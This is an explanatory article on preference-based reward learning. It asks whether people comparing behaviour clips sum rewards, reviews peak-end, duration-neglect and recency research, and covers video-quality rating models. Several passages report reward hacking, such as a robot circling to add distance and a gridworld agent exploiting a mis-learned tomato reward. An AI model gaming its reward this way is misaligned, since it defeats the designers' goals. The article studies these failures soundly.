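# Peak-end, recency and myopic effects when people judge clips of behaviour for reward learning

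## Learning rewards from compared clips, and the assumption that viewers add up

Preference-based reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and a program infers from their choices what the system should aim for. In the best-known form, a person watches two short video clips and picks the better one. Turning these choices into a numerical goal requires a theory of how people choose. The usual theory is that viewers add up the value of every moment in each clip and pick the clip with the larger total, with some random error. But psychologists have found that when people look back on painful and pleasant episodes, their judgments depend heavily on the most intense moment and the last moment, and very little on duration. If people judge clips of a robot the same way, the usual method infers the wrong goal from their choices.

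### Agent, reward, policy

A delivery robot carrying parcels along a pavement can serve as an example. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and error, the robot is the *agent*. Time is divided into steps, perhaps ten a second. The *state* at each step is the robot's situation, including its position and speed, the kerb and the people nearby. The *action* is what the robot does in that state, such as steering, braking or speeding up. A *reward* is a number for that state and action, high for progress toward the customer's door and low for hitting a kerb. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, though many systems discount later rewards, shrinking them by a constant factor per step. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training changes the policy to make its average return as high as possible.

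Somebody has to supply the reward, but Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that success in a household or on a busy street is hard to define, and that agents exploit loopholes in the definitions they get. A designer who rewards the delivery robot for each metre it travels may well get a robot that circles the block to add distance. Asking people to compare behaviours avoids having to specify the goal. Kaufmann and colleagues trace that idea to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. It later became central to training large language models, where people usually compare whole answers.

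### From two clips to a reward function

The standard recipe comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled it up to deep neural networks. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program cuts short clips, or *segments*, from the recordings. Each clip is a sequence of states and actions. The program shows a person two clips, and the person can pick either one, call them equally good, or say they can't compare them, in which case the program discards the pair. A reward network learns from these choices, the policy trains on the rewards it predicts, and the improved policy produces new clips to compare. The program chooses the pairs for which the predictions of several copies of the reward network differ most.

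All three processes need to run at once. When Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played very long rallies.

The step that matters most here is the fitting of the reward. It needs a *preference model*, a formula for the probability that a person prefers one segment to another, given a reward function r. The standard one is

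$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{t \in A} r(s_t, a_t) - \sum_{t \in B} r(s_t, a_t)\Big), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Each sum is the *partial return* of a segment, the total reward earned within it with every step counted equally. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, and Elo chess ratings work on the same principle. Fitting r means minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. A tie counts as half a choice for each segment.

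Suppose clip A shows the delivery robot rolling along steadily for five steps, and the current reward network gives each step 0.5, for a partial return of 2.5. In clip B the robot goes faster but hits a kerb at the third step, and the network's values are 1, 1, −2, 1 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5. The difference is 1, and logistic(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 viewers in 100 will prefer A. The loss is 0.31 if the viewer picks A and 1.31 if the viewer picks B, so training changes the network's reward estimates more when the viewer picks B.

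Because the model adds up the rewards in a clip, the derivative of the loss is the same for every step in that clip. After a surprising vote for B, all five of its steps, including the kerb strike, get an upward push of 0.73, and all five steps of A get an equal downward push. Only further comparisons in which kerb strikes appear in the losing clip can bring the value of a kerb strike back down.

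Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, since people still make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. This lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

Comparisons leave a good deal open even if viewers really do add up. Raising every reward by the same constant changes no prediction between clips of equal length, which is why the 2017 system rescales its learned rewards to an average of zero. A more awkward gap concerns how a clip's total divides among its steps. Clip B would have the same partial return if every step were worth 0.3 and the kerb strike cost nothing. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that this ambiguity does real damage, because training reads the values off one step at a time. On ten simulated manipulation tasks with 500 comparisons each, policies trained on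 the learned step values succeeded 63% to 67% of the time, against 78% for policies trained on the totals of whole segments. (Their model adds up advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, but the arithmetic of the ambiguity is the same.)

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives an example of such an error in a small gridworld. The agent should water every tomato plant, and earns true reward only on its first visit to each. After 1,800 simulated comparisons of whole runs, the standard method had learned to reward every entry into a tomato square. This reward fit the comparisons well because runs with more tomato squares kept winning, but the agent trained on it stayed on a single tomato.

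### Three claims inside one sum

The *summed-reward assumption* is that a person's choice between segments depends only on the segments' partial returns, plus noise. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, explain that this requires the viewer to assess each state and action independently, then add up the results accurately and without weights. Any of these three requirements can fail separately.

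One assumption is that each step has its own value. A kerb strike subtracts 2 points whether it is the robot's only mistake or its fifth, and whether the stretch before it was smooth or rough. Research on how people rate episodes that improve or deteriorate bears on this assumption. The *peak-end rule*, the finding that the most intense moment and the final moment predict people's overall evaluations well, is also relevant because a moment is a peak only relative to the moments around it. The 2017 system already relaxed the assumption slightly. For Atari video games, its reward depended on the last four observations, and Christiano and colleagues noted that a recurrent network could take in the whole history. A reward that depends on earlier steps as well as the current one is a *non-Markovian reward*.

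The sum also gives all steps the same weight. If the kerb strike in clip B moved from the third step to the last, the partial return would still be 1.5 and the prediction still 73% for A. A viewer with a *recency effect*, who gives more weight to whatever came last, would choose A more often than that. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their formula in effect models a person who is indifferent to when things happen, and add that discounting, or inferring the person's own discount function, would also have been reasonable. *Duration neglect*, the finding that an episode's length has little effect on how people evaluate it afterwards, could also change how much weight viewers give a bad spell within a clip, even though the two clips in a comparison are usually equally long. Three steps of scraping along the kerb lower the sum three times as much as one step does, but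 they may lower a viewer's impression of the clip hardly more than one step does.

Finally, the sum leaves out everything beyond the clip. If a clip ends when a robot is one metre from the customer's door, the robot gets no credit for the delivery it is about to make. Work on end-state value (the return still to be earned from where a clip stops) and on regret (how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones) addresses this omission. Bewley and Lecue add that viewers may also react to near misses.

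In the 2017 experiments, labellers comparing clips of the driving game Enduro tended to reward any progress toward passing another car, even when it had not yet earned points, so they were clearly not adding up the game's score. The agent trained on their choices beat one trained on the real score with a comparable algorithm. The summed-reward assumption can still hold if labellers valued each moment of closing in on a car, but not if they were looking ahead to the overtaking.

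Similarly, a viewer who prefers a clip that ends well may be giving too much weight to the last second or may be thinking sensibly about what happens next, and we can't tell which from a single choice.

Bewley and Lecue attribute the assumption that viewers add up step rewards to its simplicity and mathematical convenience, and they concede that it may significantly misdescribe how people judge. It is convenient because reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum of step rewards, so a preference model built on the same sum yields rewards that any of them can use unmodified. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, still describe the partial-return model as the one most of the literature assumes, though they adopt a different one.

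### What the viewer's verdict measures

Psychologists distinguish the sum of an experience's moments from how a person judges the experience afterwards. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, start from how good or bad an experience is at one instant, which they call *instant utility*. Kahneman also calls this *moment utility*, the term that appears in the Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Vs. Experience*. *Total utility* is moment utility added up over the duration of an episode. The 1997 paper derives that rule from axioms, one of which is that no instant counts for more merely because of when it occurs. *Remembered utility* is a person's overall evaluation of an episode after it ends.

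In these terms, the reward of a step corresponds to moment utility, and the partial return corresponds to total utility, with a sum in place of an integral. Viewers judge a clip after it ends, so their verdict reports remembered utility. The preference model nevertheless treats the verdict as a noisy measurement of total utility. Kahneman and colleagues distinguish remembered from total utility, and the two differed in their experiments.

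The parallel is limited because moment utility is a person's own pleasure or pain, and a viewer feels little of either when a robot hits a kerb. Judging a performance may also be a different mental task from recalling how an experience felt, so experiments would need to test whether the psychological results carry over.

Another difference is that the psychologists recorded moment utility directly, for instance by having people move a knob while they watched a film, so they could check the later verdict against it. In reward learning, nobody records moment utility. The program infers it from the verdicts by assuming that viewers add up the moments to reach a verdict, so the data contain no independent record that could expose a mistake in that assumption.

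### How long the clips are

The clips in the 2017 experiments lasted one to two seconds. Contractors with a sentence or two of instruction took three to five seconds over an average query, and each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, but beyond a certain length, viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. The team chose roughly the shortest length at which this was true. Comparing single frames worked much worse on the simulated robots and would have needed many more comparisons. On the game Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

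They asked for comparisons instead of scores mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. In a second test, a program that knew the true rewards replaced the human. On the simulated robots, learning from the program's comparisons worked much better than learning from its exact reward totals, probably because the totals varied so much in scale. On Atari, neither format was consistently better.

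With 700 comparisons, agents came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. This gives only limited support to the summed-reward assumption, because the program that stood in for a human followed the assumption exactly. Real people's labels on the robot tasks ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on one task where people were instructed to favour an upright posture and did better. Human labels also tended to do worse on the Atari games, for which Christiano and colleagues suggest labelling errors, disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of work as causes. Viewers who do not add up rewards would also produce a shortfall, and the results do not show which explanation is correct.

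Recent studies use clips of widely varying lengths, usually measured in simulator steps, which do not convert into seconds at any fixed rate. Assmus and colleagues test segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps with simulated judges who add a rough guess about the future to the rewards they see. For a fixed amount of viewing, shorter segments make the result depend more on that guess, while longer ones leave fewer samples to average over. In their simulations, the best length grew with the total amount of viewing. Taranovic and colleagues use 64 steps because, they argue, very short segments give too little context to judge. On two of their tasks, ten people compared videos side by side. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated single clips. For a reaching arm, 50 steps were enough because they covered the whole episode. Clips of a hopping robot ran up to 200 steps,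 since 50 showed too little of the behaviour and much longer clips make the reward harder to learn.

Other studies compare entire attempts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use simulated labels for whole runs of 100, 192 and 300 steps, and for 1,920-step pieces of a simulated insulin-dosing task. In robotics, *CLIFT* (2026) calibrates a reward model with human choices on 100 pairs of rollouts, and *Robometer* (2026) trains a reward model that compares full videos of two attempts.

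Clip length affects the three claims differently. If every run starts and ends in the same place, a viewer shown whole runs has nothing outside the clip to take into account. This is part of why Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prefer whole runs, although they acknowledge that short segments remain more common. But viewers have much more time to forget the middle of a whole run than the middle of a two-second clip, so lengthening the clips to deal with anticipation may make memory matter more.

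## The peak-end rule and duration neglect in remembered experience

In 1992 Varey and Kahneman asked people to judge how bad an unpleasant experience had been for somebody else. The judges saw only a row of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, which the person had supposedly given every five minutes during an experience such as listening to loud drilling. One row was 2, 5, 8 and another was 2, 5, 8, 4. The longer row contains all the discomfort of the shorter one plus five more minutes of it, but the judges considered it much less unpleasant. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) reports that the worst and last numbers in a row, given equal weight, accounted for 94% of the variance in the judgments. Adding the length of the episode raised that by only 3 percentage points.

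Someone who judges an episode by adding up its moments can't reach this judgment, because the shorter row totals 15 and the longer one 19. Adding discomfort to the end of an episode should always make it worse, a principle psychologists call *temporal monotonicity*. A series of experiments then tested whether people also violate this principle when they feel the pain themselves.

### The rule as a formula

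The peak-end rule puts remembered utility at

$$\text{remembered utility} = a \cdot u_{\text{peak}} + b \cdot u_{\text{end}},$$

where $u_{\text{peak}}$ is moment utility at the most intense moment (the worst moment of a painful episode, the best moment of a pleasant one) and $u_{\text{end}}$ is moment utility at the close. The weights a and b are positive, and Kahneman's group usually made them equal. Total utility is instead the sum over every moment. Here are three invented episodes of pain, rated once a minute from 0 to 10, with a and b both set to one half. Higher scores are worse.

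| Episode | Pain in each minute | Total | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 18 | 3.6 | 7 |
| B | 6, 6, 7, 5, 3 | 27 | 5.4 | 5 |
| C | 2, 2, 3, 4, 7, 5, 3 | 26 | 3.7 | 5 |

Episode B contains 50% more pain than episode A over the same five minutes, but the peak-end rule predicts that people will remember A as worse because it ends at its worst point. Episode C is A with two milder minutes added at the end. C has more total pain than A and a very slightly higher average, but the rule predicts that people will remember it as less painful.

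The peak-end formula differs from a sum in two ways that need separate evidence. It averages, so length has no effect, and it selects, so most moments get no weight. Selection is the main concern for reward learning. If two clips are equally long, a viewer who averaged every moment would rank them the same way as a viewer who added the moments up. A viewer who gave most of the weight to the worst step and the last step would sometimes rank them differently, which would violate the summed-reward assumption.

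### Films in two lengths

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 Berkeley students sixteen short, plotless films. Twelve of the films had two versions, the short one being roughly the first third of the long one. Six of these twelve were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier or a puppy playing with a flower, and six were aversive, including an amputation and victims of the Holocaust. The pleasant films lasted 37 or 111 seconds on average, and the aversive ones 29 or 84. Each student saw half of the films in the long version and the other half in the short version.

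While watching, each student moved a sliding knob that lit up to seven green lights for good feelings or up to seven red ones for bad feelings, and a computer recorded the knob's position every second. After each film, the student marked a point on a 100-millimetre line to show how much pleasure or discomfort the film had given overall. Fredrickson and Kahneman used the most extreme knob rating as the peak and the average rating over the last ten seconds as the end.

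For the pleasant films, peak and end together correlated .78 with the overall verdict, while length correlated .13. For the aversive films, the correlations were .69 and .25. Long aversive films got worse verdicts than short ones (65 points against 55), but the students' feelings also got worse as those films went on. Once Fredrickson and Kahneman controlled for peak and end, the correlation between length and verdict fell to about zero for both kinds of film. This fits their definition of duration neglect, which is that length has little or no effect on the verdict beyond its effect on the feelings themselves. The students still noticed the difference in length, and on average estimated that the long films lasted twice as long as the short ones.

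Two of the pleasant films scored lower in the long version. One, of waves breaking on a beach, scored 51 points at 29 seconds long and 45 at 100 seconds, although the average knob rating stayed positive throughout. If viewers had judged the film by adding up their pleasure, the longer version would have scored higher.

A second experiment, with 96 students, did not use the knob and instead asked for a ranking at the end of the session. The students had to advise which films to put on a tape for future viewers to give most people as much pleasure, or as little displeasure, as possible. For the aversive films, length correlated .24 with the ranking among students who knew about the task beforehand and .12 among those who did not, but this difference did not reach the usual threshold for significance. If the difference is real, duration matters even less when people judge from memory.

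All this is good evidence that people don't judge an experience by adding up its moments, but much weaker evidence that they judge it by selected moments such as the peak and the end. Fredrickson and Kahneman deliberately chose films whose second-by-second ratings varied little, and when a film is equally unpleasant throughout, its peak, end and average ratings are nearly the same. For the aversive films, peak and end ratings correlated .91, and the end rating added almost nothing once the peak was known. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated each film's average rating but left it out of their main analysis because it added no new information.

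### Choosing the longer pain

In the best-known experiment in this literature, Kahneman, Fredrickson and their co-workers had 32 male students hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In another trial, the students held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenter secretly let the water warm by about one degree. The slightly warmer water still hurt. The order of the trials varied between students. The students expected a third trial, and before it they were told they could choose which of the first two to repeat.

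Twenty-two of the 32 students chose to repeat the longer trial. This choice did not minimise pain, since the first 60 seconds of the two trials felt about the same (8.4 and 8.3 on a discomfort meter that ran from 0 to 14) and the longer trial added half a minute of discomfort. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra half minute, 17 chose the longer trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no relief, five chose it. The peak-end rule predicts both results, because without relief the two trials have about the same peak and the same end. In a repeat of the experiment without the meter, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial, so rating pain from moment to moment did not cause the effect.

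The students generally knew which trial had lasted longer but made little use of this when choosing. Their choices correlated .80 with their comparison of overall discomfort in the two trials and .16 with their comparison of durations. After comparing the durations, one student muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense." Most recalled the longer trial as less uncomfortable overall, which was wrong because it contained everything in the shorter trial and more.

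Schreiber and Kahneman (2000) found the same pattern with unpleasant noise. As Kahneman and colleagues describe it in *Back to Bentham?*, listeners heard two sounds in immediate succession and said which they would rather hear again. In one pair, one sound was ten seconds of noise at 78 decibels, and the other was the same ten seconds followed by four more at 66 decibels. Listeners significantly preferred the longer sound, and the preference persisted over a series of ten choices, five of which were between a long sound and a short one.

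But noise that drops from one steady level to a lower one also becomes less unpleasant on average, so a listener who averaged every second would choose the longer sound too. The noise experiment therefore cannot show whether listeners averaged every second or used only the peak and the end. Varey and Kahneman's rows of numbers distinguish the two rules a little better. Adding a 4 to the row 2, 5, 8 lowers its average only from 5 to 4.75 but lowers the peak-end score from 8 to 6, and the judges saw a large improvement.

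### Patients and the people watching them

In a study published in 1996, Redelmeier and Kahneman examined pain in patients at a Toronto hospital, including 154 undergoing a colonoscopy. These patients reported their pain every 60 seconds and afterwards rated the total pain of the procedure. Kahneman and colleagues report that this rating correlated .67 with the average of peak and end pain but only .03 with the procedure's length, even though length varied widely (mean 23 minutes, standard deviation 13).

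The doctors in this study are more relevant to clip judgments than the patients, because they were judging someone else's experience. They rated each patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's minute-by-minute reports, and their ratings also followed the worst and last moments rather than duration. When Redelmeier and Kahneman asked the doctors whether the patient should have had more anaesthetic, the answers correlated only .05 with the length of the procedure. However, the doctors were present for the whole of each procedure and judged it on its own, whereas people judging clips compare two short videos.

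These are correlations, and a patient with a bad ending may have had a bad time throughout. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, therefore randomly assigned half of 682 patients to a gentler ending, in which the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This is uncomfortable but usually milder than what came before. Pain over the last three minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in this group and 2.5 in the other. The patients with the gentler ending rated the whole procedure 4.4 out of 10 for discomfort, against 4.9 for the others. They also ranked it as less unpleasant in a list of bad experiences that included two days in bed with flu.

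The benefit of the extended procedure for later medical care is less certain than popular accounts suggest. Over a median of about five years, 53% of patients who had it and 48% of those who did not returned for another colonoscopy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was statistically significant only after adjustment for each patient's history, reason for examination and findings.

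So a milder ending does cause a milder memory. The correlations in the same trial are less kind to the peak-end rule. Here is how well various measures of pain predicted the later discomfort rating:

| Measure | Correlation with later rating |
|---|---|
| Average pain | .56 |
| Peak pain | .44 |
| Middle three minutes | .40 |
| Final three minutes | .33 |
| First three minutes | .32 |
| Duration | .10 |

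Redelmeier and colleagues list peak and end separately, and a score combining them might have predicted the memory as well as the average did. But the final minutes predicted the memory hardly any better than the first ones. The weak correlation between duration and the rating is evidence against the idea that patients add up their pain, because long procedures were as painful per minute as short ones and so contained much more pain in total. Sedation doesn't explain the weak correlation, since duration correlated only .01 with the rating among the roughly one in nine patients who had no anaesthetic medication.

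Plain averaging also doesn't easily explain this trial's results. Average pain was only 0.2 points lower in the group with the gentler ending, while the later ratings differed by 0.5. This is only weak evidence of extra weight on the ending, because both differences are small and the group also had slightly less pain in the opening minutes.

### Why a few moments might stand for the whole

Kahneman and colleagues propose that people judge an episode by constructing a *representative moment*, which is like a collage of several striking instants, including the peak and the end. Their emotional response to this collage becomes their judgement of the episode. The collage doesn't represent how long the episode lasted, even when the person knows its duration.

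Fredrickson and Kahneman compare the memory of an episode to a handful of photographs rather than a film. Someone who replayed a film in memory could weigh each incident by how long it took, but photographs don't record duration. Mathematically, the remembered judgment is a weighted average of moment utilities, in which the weights sum to one however long the episode is and most of them are zero. Extra length therefore doesn't change the judgment if it brings no new striking moments.

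One explanation for duration neglect is attention. People agree that time matters when they think about it, and courts measure the severity of a sentence in years, but salient moments come to mind more readily than durations do. If so, making duration easier to see should weaken the neglect. Indeed, duration neglect can disappear when people judge someone's discomfort from a graph instead of a list of numbers.

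People's ratings of a sequence reflect even items that they fail to recall afterwards. The peak-end rule therefore can't be fully explained by the simpler idea that people judge only what they still remember, and remember extreme and recent moments most easily.

An experiment by Fredrickson from 1991 suggests that people give weight to endings because they see them as endings, not just because they are recent. Students talked with a new acquaintance for several hours. Some believed the conversations would finish that day, and others expected to continue on another day. Among those who thought the conversations were over, feelings during the last one corresponded closely to their overall verdict on the relationship. Among those who expected to continue, there was no correspondence, even though the last conversation was just as recent for them, so recency alone can't explain the result.

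Clips usually end wherever a program cut the recording. A viewer who last sees a robot halfway along a pavement has no reason to treat that frame as the end of an event. If endings affect judgements because of their meaning, end effects should be weak for such clips and stronger for clips that finish with a delivery or a fall.

### A tie with the average

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes in a meta-analysis. The peak-end score correlated .58 with people's overall evaluations (95% confidence interval .49 to .66), and the relationship held across the boundary conditions they tested. The first moment, the moment of lowest intensity (the trough), the trend over the episode and the variability of the ratings all predicted evaluations less well than the peak-end score. Duration had essentially no effect. The average over all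 moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak-end score did.

A correlation of .58 means that the score accounts for about a third of the variance in evaluations, far less than the 94% that Varey and Kahneman found with rows of numbers. The score predicts evaluations better than the first moment or the trough does, but it would tend to do so even if people weighted every moment equally, because two moments contain more information than one.

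The near-zero effect of duration is evidence against the idea that people add up the moments of an experience. The peak-end score and the average predict remembered ratings about equally well, which is hard to explain if people select only a few moments. Including the other moments should usually make the prediction worse if people use only the peak and the end, and leaving most moments out should make it worse if people average them all. Neither happened, so the two scores must be strongly correlated in the episodes that psychologists have studied.

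Alaybek and colleagues reasonably call the rule an efficient heuristic. A hospital can forecast how patients will remember a procedure from just two numbers, the peak and the end. But reward learning requires knowing how much weight each moment received, which a high correlation does not establish.

*Peak-End rule versus average utility* (Cojuharenco and Ryvkin, 2008) describes two conditions under which peak-end and average ratings overlap. The first is that people perceive the same stimuli differently. Someone who finds everything painful will have a high peak, a high end and a high average. The second is that each moment resembles the one before it, so the last moment carries a lot of information about the earlier ones.

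A small calculation illustrates how strong the first of these can be. Suppose that a person's pain in any minute is a personal level plus a random fluctuation that is independent from minute to minute. Let V be the variance of personal levels across people, W the variance of the fluctuations and T the number of minutes. The average contains the full personal level and one T-th of the last minute's fluctuation, which gives

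$$\text{correlation (last minute, average)} = \sqrt{\frac{V + W/T}{V + W}}.$$

If everybody judged a 20-minute episode by its exact average, the last minute would get one twentieth of the weight. Their judgments would still correlate .72 with pain in the last minute if pain varied as much between people as it did from minute to minute within a person (V = W), and .90 if V were four times W. A researcher who looked only at that correlation might conclude that endings dominate memory. The correlation would be higher still if pain tended to persist from one minute to the next.

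Cojuharenco and Ryvkin point out that someone who compares experiences by peak and end may well prefer the ones that are better on average. A viewer who judged clips strictly by this rule would therefore make little error on smooth clips, but more on clips with a single sharp event or a final second unlike the rest.

To find out which moments shape people's judgements of an experience, an experiment has to vary the peak and the end independently of the average. The randomised colonoscopy trial did this for the ending, as did Varey and Kahneman's invented rows of discomfort ratings. The results suggest that people give some extra weight to how an experience ends, but they don't show that people disregard the rest.

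### Where the rule gives way

Kahneman and colleagues never offered the peak-end rule as a complete theory. In the cold-water paper, they expect duration to matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people anticipated, and they suspect that some memories depend mostly on how an episode began. They also accept that the rate of improvement or deterioration matters. Carmon and Kahneman found a case in which the peak did not affect people's overall judgment. People in a simulated queue were pleased when they joined a short line and stayed hopeful for a good while, even when it moved slowly. Their mood turned sharply negative once they gave up hope of a quick finish, and Fredrickson and Kahneman report that their overall judgment reflected only that final disappointment.

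Others have questioned whether the end has any special status. Researchers can reproduce the usual end effect and still find that other processes produce it, and that an event gains no extra influence merely from coming last. This fits Fredrickson's conversations, where the last session counted only for people who thought it closed the relationship. A preference model that gives a fixed bonus to the final steps of every clip could therefore be wrong, even if people often favour clips that finish well.

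The peak-end rule also does worse as episodes get longer and more varied, and evaluations of whole days do not appear to follow it. When people look back on a holiday, the happiness of its most memorable or unusual 24 hours predicts their overall verdict better than the peak or the end, although the holiday's length still matters very little. Tests with simple pleasures such as sweets have given the rule little support. People do take duration into account for things they know well, such as a ringing telephone or their own commute. An experienced labeller who has watched thousands of clips of the same robot might therefore give duration more weight than a student with a hand in cold water does.

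The classic experiments also don't resemble clip comparison very closely. Kahneman and colleagues note that the episodes in their review were short, the subjects were passive, and no episode mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. Clips of behaviour are short and their viewers are passive too, but the clips often mix good and bad moments. A robot may make excellent progress and then hit a kerb. The peak-end formula does not specify whether the peak of that clip is the best stretch of driving, the collision, or whichever is further from neutral, and each reading could lead to a different judgement.

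How the alternatives are presented may matter even more. Kahneman and colleagues mention unpublished experiments in which people chose between written profiles of a short painful trial and a longer one that contained it. Almost all picked the short one. When people judged such profiles one at a time, most followed the peak-end rule and rated the longer one better. People seem to make this mistake when they compare two overall impressions without comparing the experiences moment by moment. Listeners who heard two noises back to back still made it, so presenting the alternatives close together in time is not enough to prevent it. Side-by-side videos fall between seeing both profiles together and judging each experience separately. The viewer can see both videos at once, but has to follow them as they play and has no profile on the screen to check when they stop.

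## How people rate video clips and sequences that vary over time

Most of the peak-end studies asked people about their own pleasure or pain. People who compare clips of a delivery robot judge how well the robot performed, and they may give each moment more equal weight than they do when remembering their own pain.

The Toronto doctors and Varey and Kahneman's judges also rated somebody else's discomfort, and they too neglected duration. In *Duration neglect by numbers*, Liersch and McKenzie (2009) gave students in San Diego rows of discomfort ratings much like the original ones. Every rating was on the page, so the students had nothing to remember. Liersch and McKenzie then tested whether the sum, the average or the peak-end score best explained each student's judgements. With lists of numbers, 59% of students mostly averaged, 19% mostly used the peak and the end, and 5% mostly added. With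 bar charts that always had room for ten bars, 37% added, 34% used the peak and the end, and 21% averaged. In a second experiment, some charts stopped where the episode stopped. Only 13% of the students who saw these charts added, against 33% of those who saw the full-width ones. Liersch and McKenzie conclude that students were judging how much of the chart the bars filled.

Pooling the students' judgements hid most of this. The mean ratings for the number lists correlated .87 with the plain average and .84 with the peak-end score, although three times as many students averaged the numbers as used the peak and the end. Without the peak-end users, who were 19% of the students, the correlations were .95 and .63. Reward learning usually pools choices too, so a reward model trained on several labellers' choices could learn a peak-end pattern that only a few of them follow.

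### Faults early and late in a television clip

Television engineers need to know how viewers judge a picture whose quality varies, so they have run experiments that are much closer to clip labelling than those using rows of numbers. Viewers with no personal stake in what they see watch a short clip and then judge something that happened on the screen.

Picture quality is also a better test of memory than behaviour is. A viewer who likes how a robot clip ends may be predicting what would happen next, but a blur in the final second has no later consequences to predict. If viewers mark a clip down more for a late blur than for an early one, memory or attention is a likelier cause than foresight.

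In *Measurement of scene-dependent quality variations in digitally coded television pictures*, Aldridge, Davidoff and colleagues (1995) found that viewers mark late faults down more than early ones. They used a digital compression method that visibly damages the picture when it has too little data. Viewers followed a standard procedure, scoring both an original and a degraded version of sequences lasting 10 or 30 seconds. In the 30-second sequences, the same fault typically shifted the rating by about half a point more on a 5-point scale if it came in the last ten seconds than if it came in the first ten. Aldridge and colleagues suspect that the limits of short-term working memory explain the difference.

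*Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality* (Hands and Avons, 2001) reports five experiments on the timing, length and severity of picture faults. Viewers rated a 30-second sequence lower when its worst stretch came at the end. The length of a fault had little effect on ratings, and its peak severity predicted them best.

The recency effect disappeared when viewers rated the picture continuously as they watched. Hands and Avons interpret their results using Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, a theory of how people revise an opinion as new evidence comes in.

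In *Comparing subjective video quality testing methodologies*, Pinson and Wolf estimated how long earlier video continues to influence a viewer's ratings. Twenty viewers rated a 30-minute session of short clips by moving a slider throughout. Half of them saw the clips in a different order, so the same clip followed different material in the two groups. If earlier video still influenced the viewers, the two groups should have rated that clip differently. This influence disappeared after about 14 seconds, and across several analyses Pinson and Wolf put the limit at 9 to 15 seconds.

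That limit applies to opinions given during viewing, and people may remember a clip differently once it is over. Pinson and Wolf also point out that their training session encouraged viewers to respond to rapid changes, so other instructions might give a different figure. After a jump from poor to excellent quality, viewers seemed to need six to eight seconds to move the slider to the right place, so part of the apparent memory may be slow adjustment. *Continuous Assessment of Image Quality*, however, compares slider ratings with separate ratings of very short fragments of the same video, and concludes that viewers follow changes in quality almost instantly. If so, people judge each moment fairly well, and the distortion arises when they combine those judgements into one overall rating.

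### A formula with a recency term and a peak term

Hamberg and de Ridder (1999), in *Time-varying Image Quality*, modelled how to predict viewers' overall rating of a video from their continuous ratings. Viewers rated a three-minute video continuously, and also gave overall ratings to segments of 10, 30, 60 and 180 seconds from the same material.

Let d be the impairment at a given moment, meaning how far the picture falls short of perfect quality. The model gives each moment a weight that shrinks exponentially with its distance from the end of the segment, with a time constant of 26 seconds. A moment 26 seconds before the end therefore has 37% of the weight of the final moment, and one 52 seconds before the end has 14%. The model then averages the impairments nonlinearly, using a power of 3, so that severe impairments count for more than their share. A natural way to write the two ingredients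 together, for a segment that ends at time T, is

$$\text{overall impairment} = \left(\frac{\sum_t w_t\, d_t^{3}}{\sum_t w_t}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad w_t = e^{-(T-t)/26}.$$

The weights produce the recency effect. The cube produces the peak effect, because a moment with an impairment of 6 contributes 27 times as much to the sum as a moment with an impairment of 2. With a power of 1 instead of 3, the formula would be an ordinary weighted average, and with a very large power it would return only the worst moment. The fitted model lies between plain averaging and the peak-end rule, and every moment keeps some weight. The weights rise gradually to their highest value at the last moment, with no separate bonus for the ending. Preference-learning benchmarks build their "myopic" simulated judges with weights of a similar shape, but without the cube.

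The formula gives the following scores for invented clips in which the impairment is 6 for one third of the time and 2 for the rest. Higher scores are worse, and the plain average is 3.3 for every clip.

| Clip length | Weight of first moment relative to last | Score if the bad third comes first | Score if the bad third comes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 93% | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 10 seconds | 68% | 4.1 | 4.4 |
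| 30 seconds | 32% | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 60 seconds | 10% | 3.3 | 5.1 |

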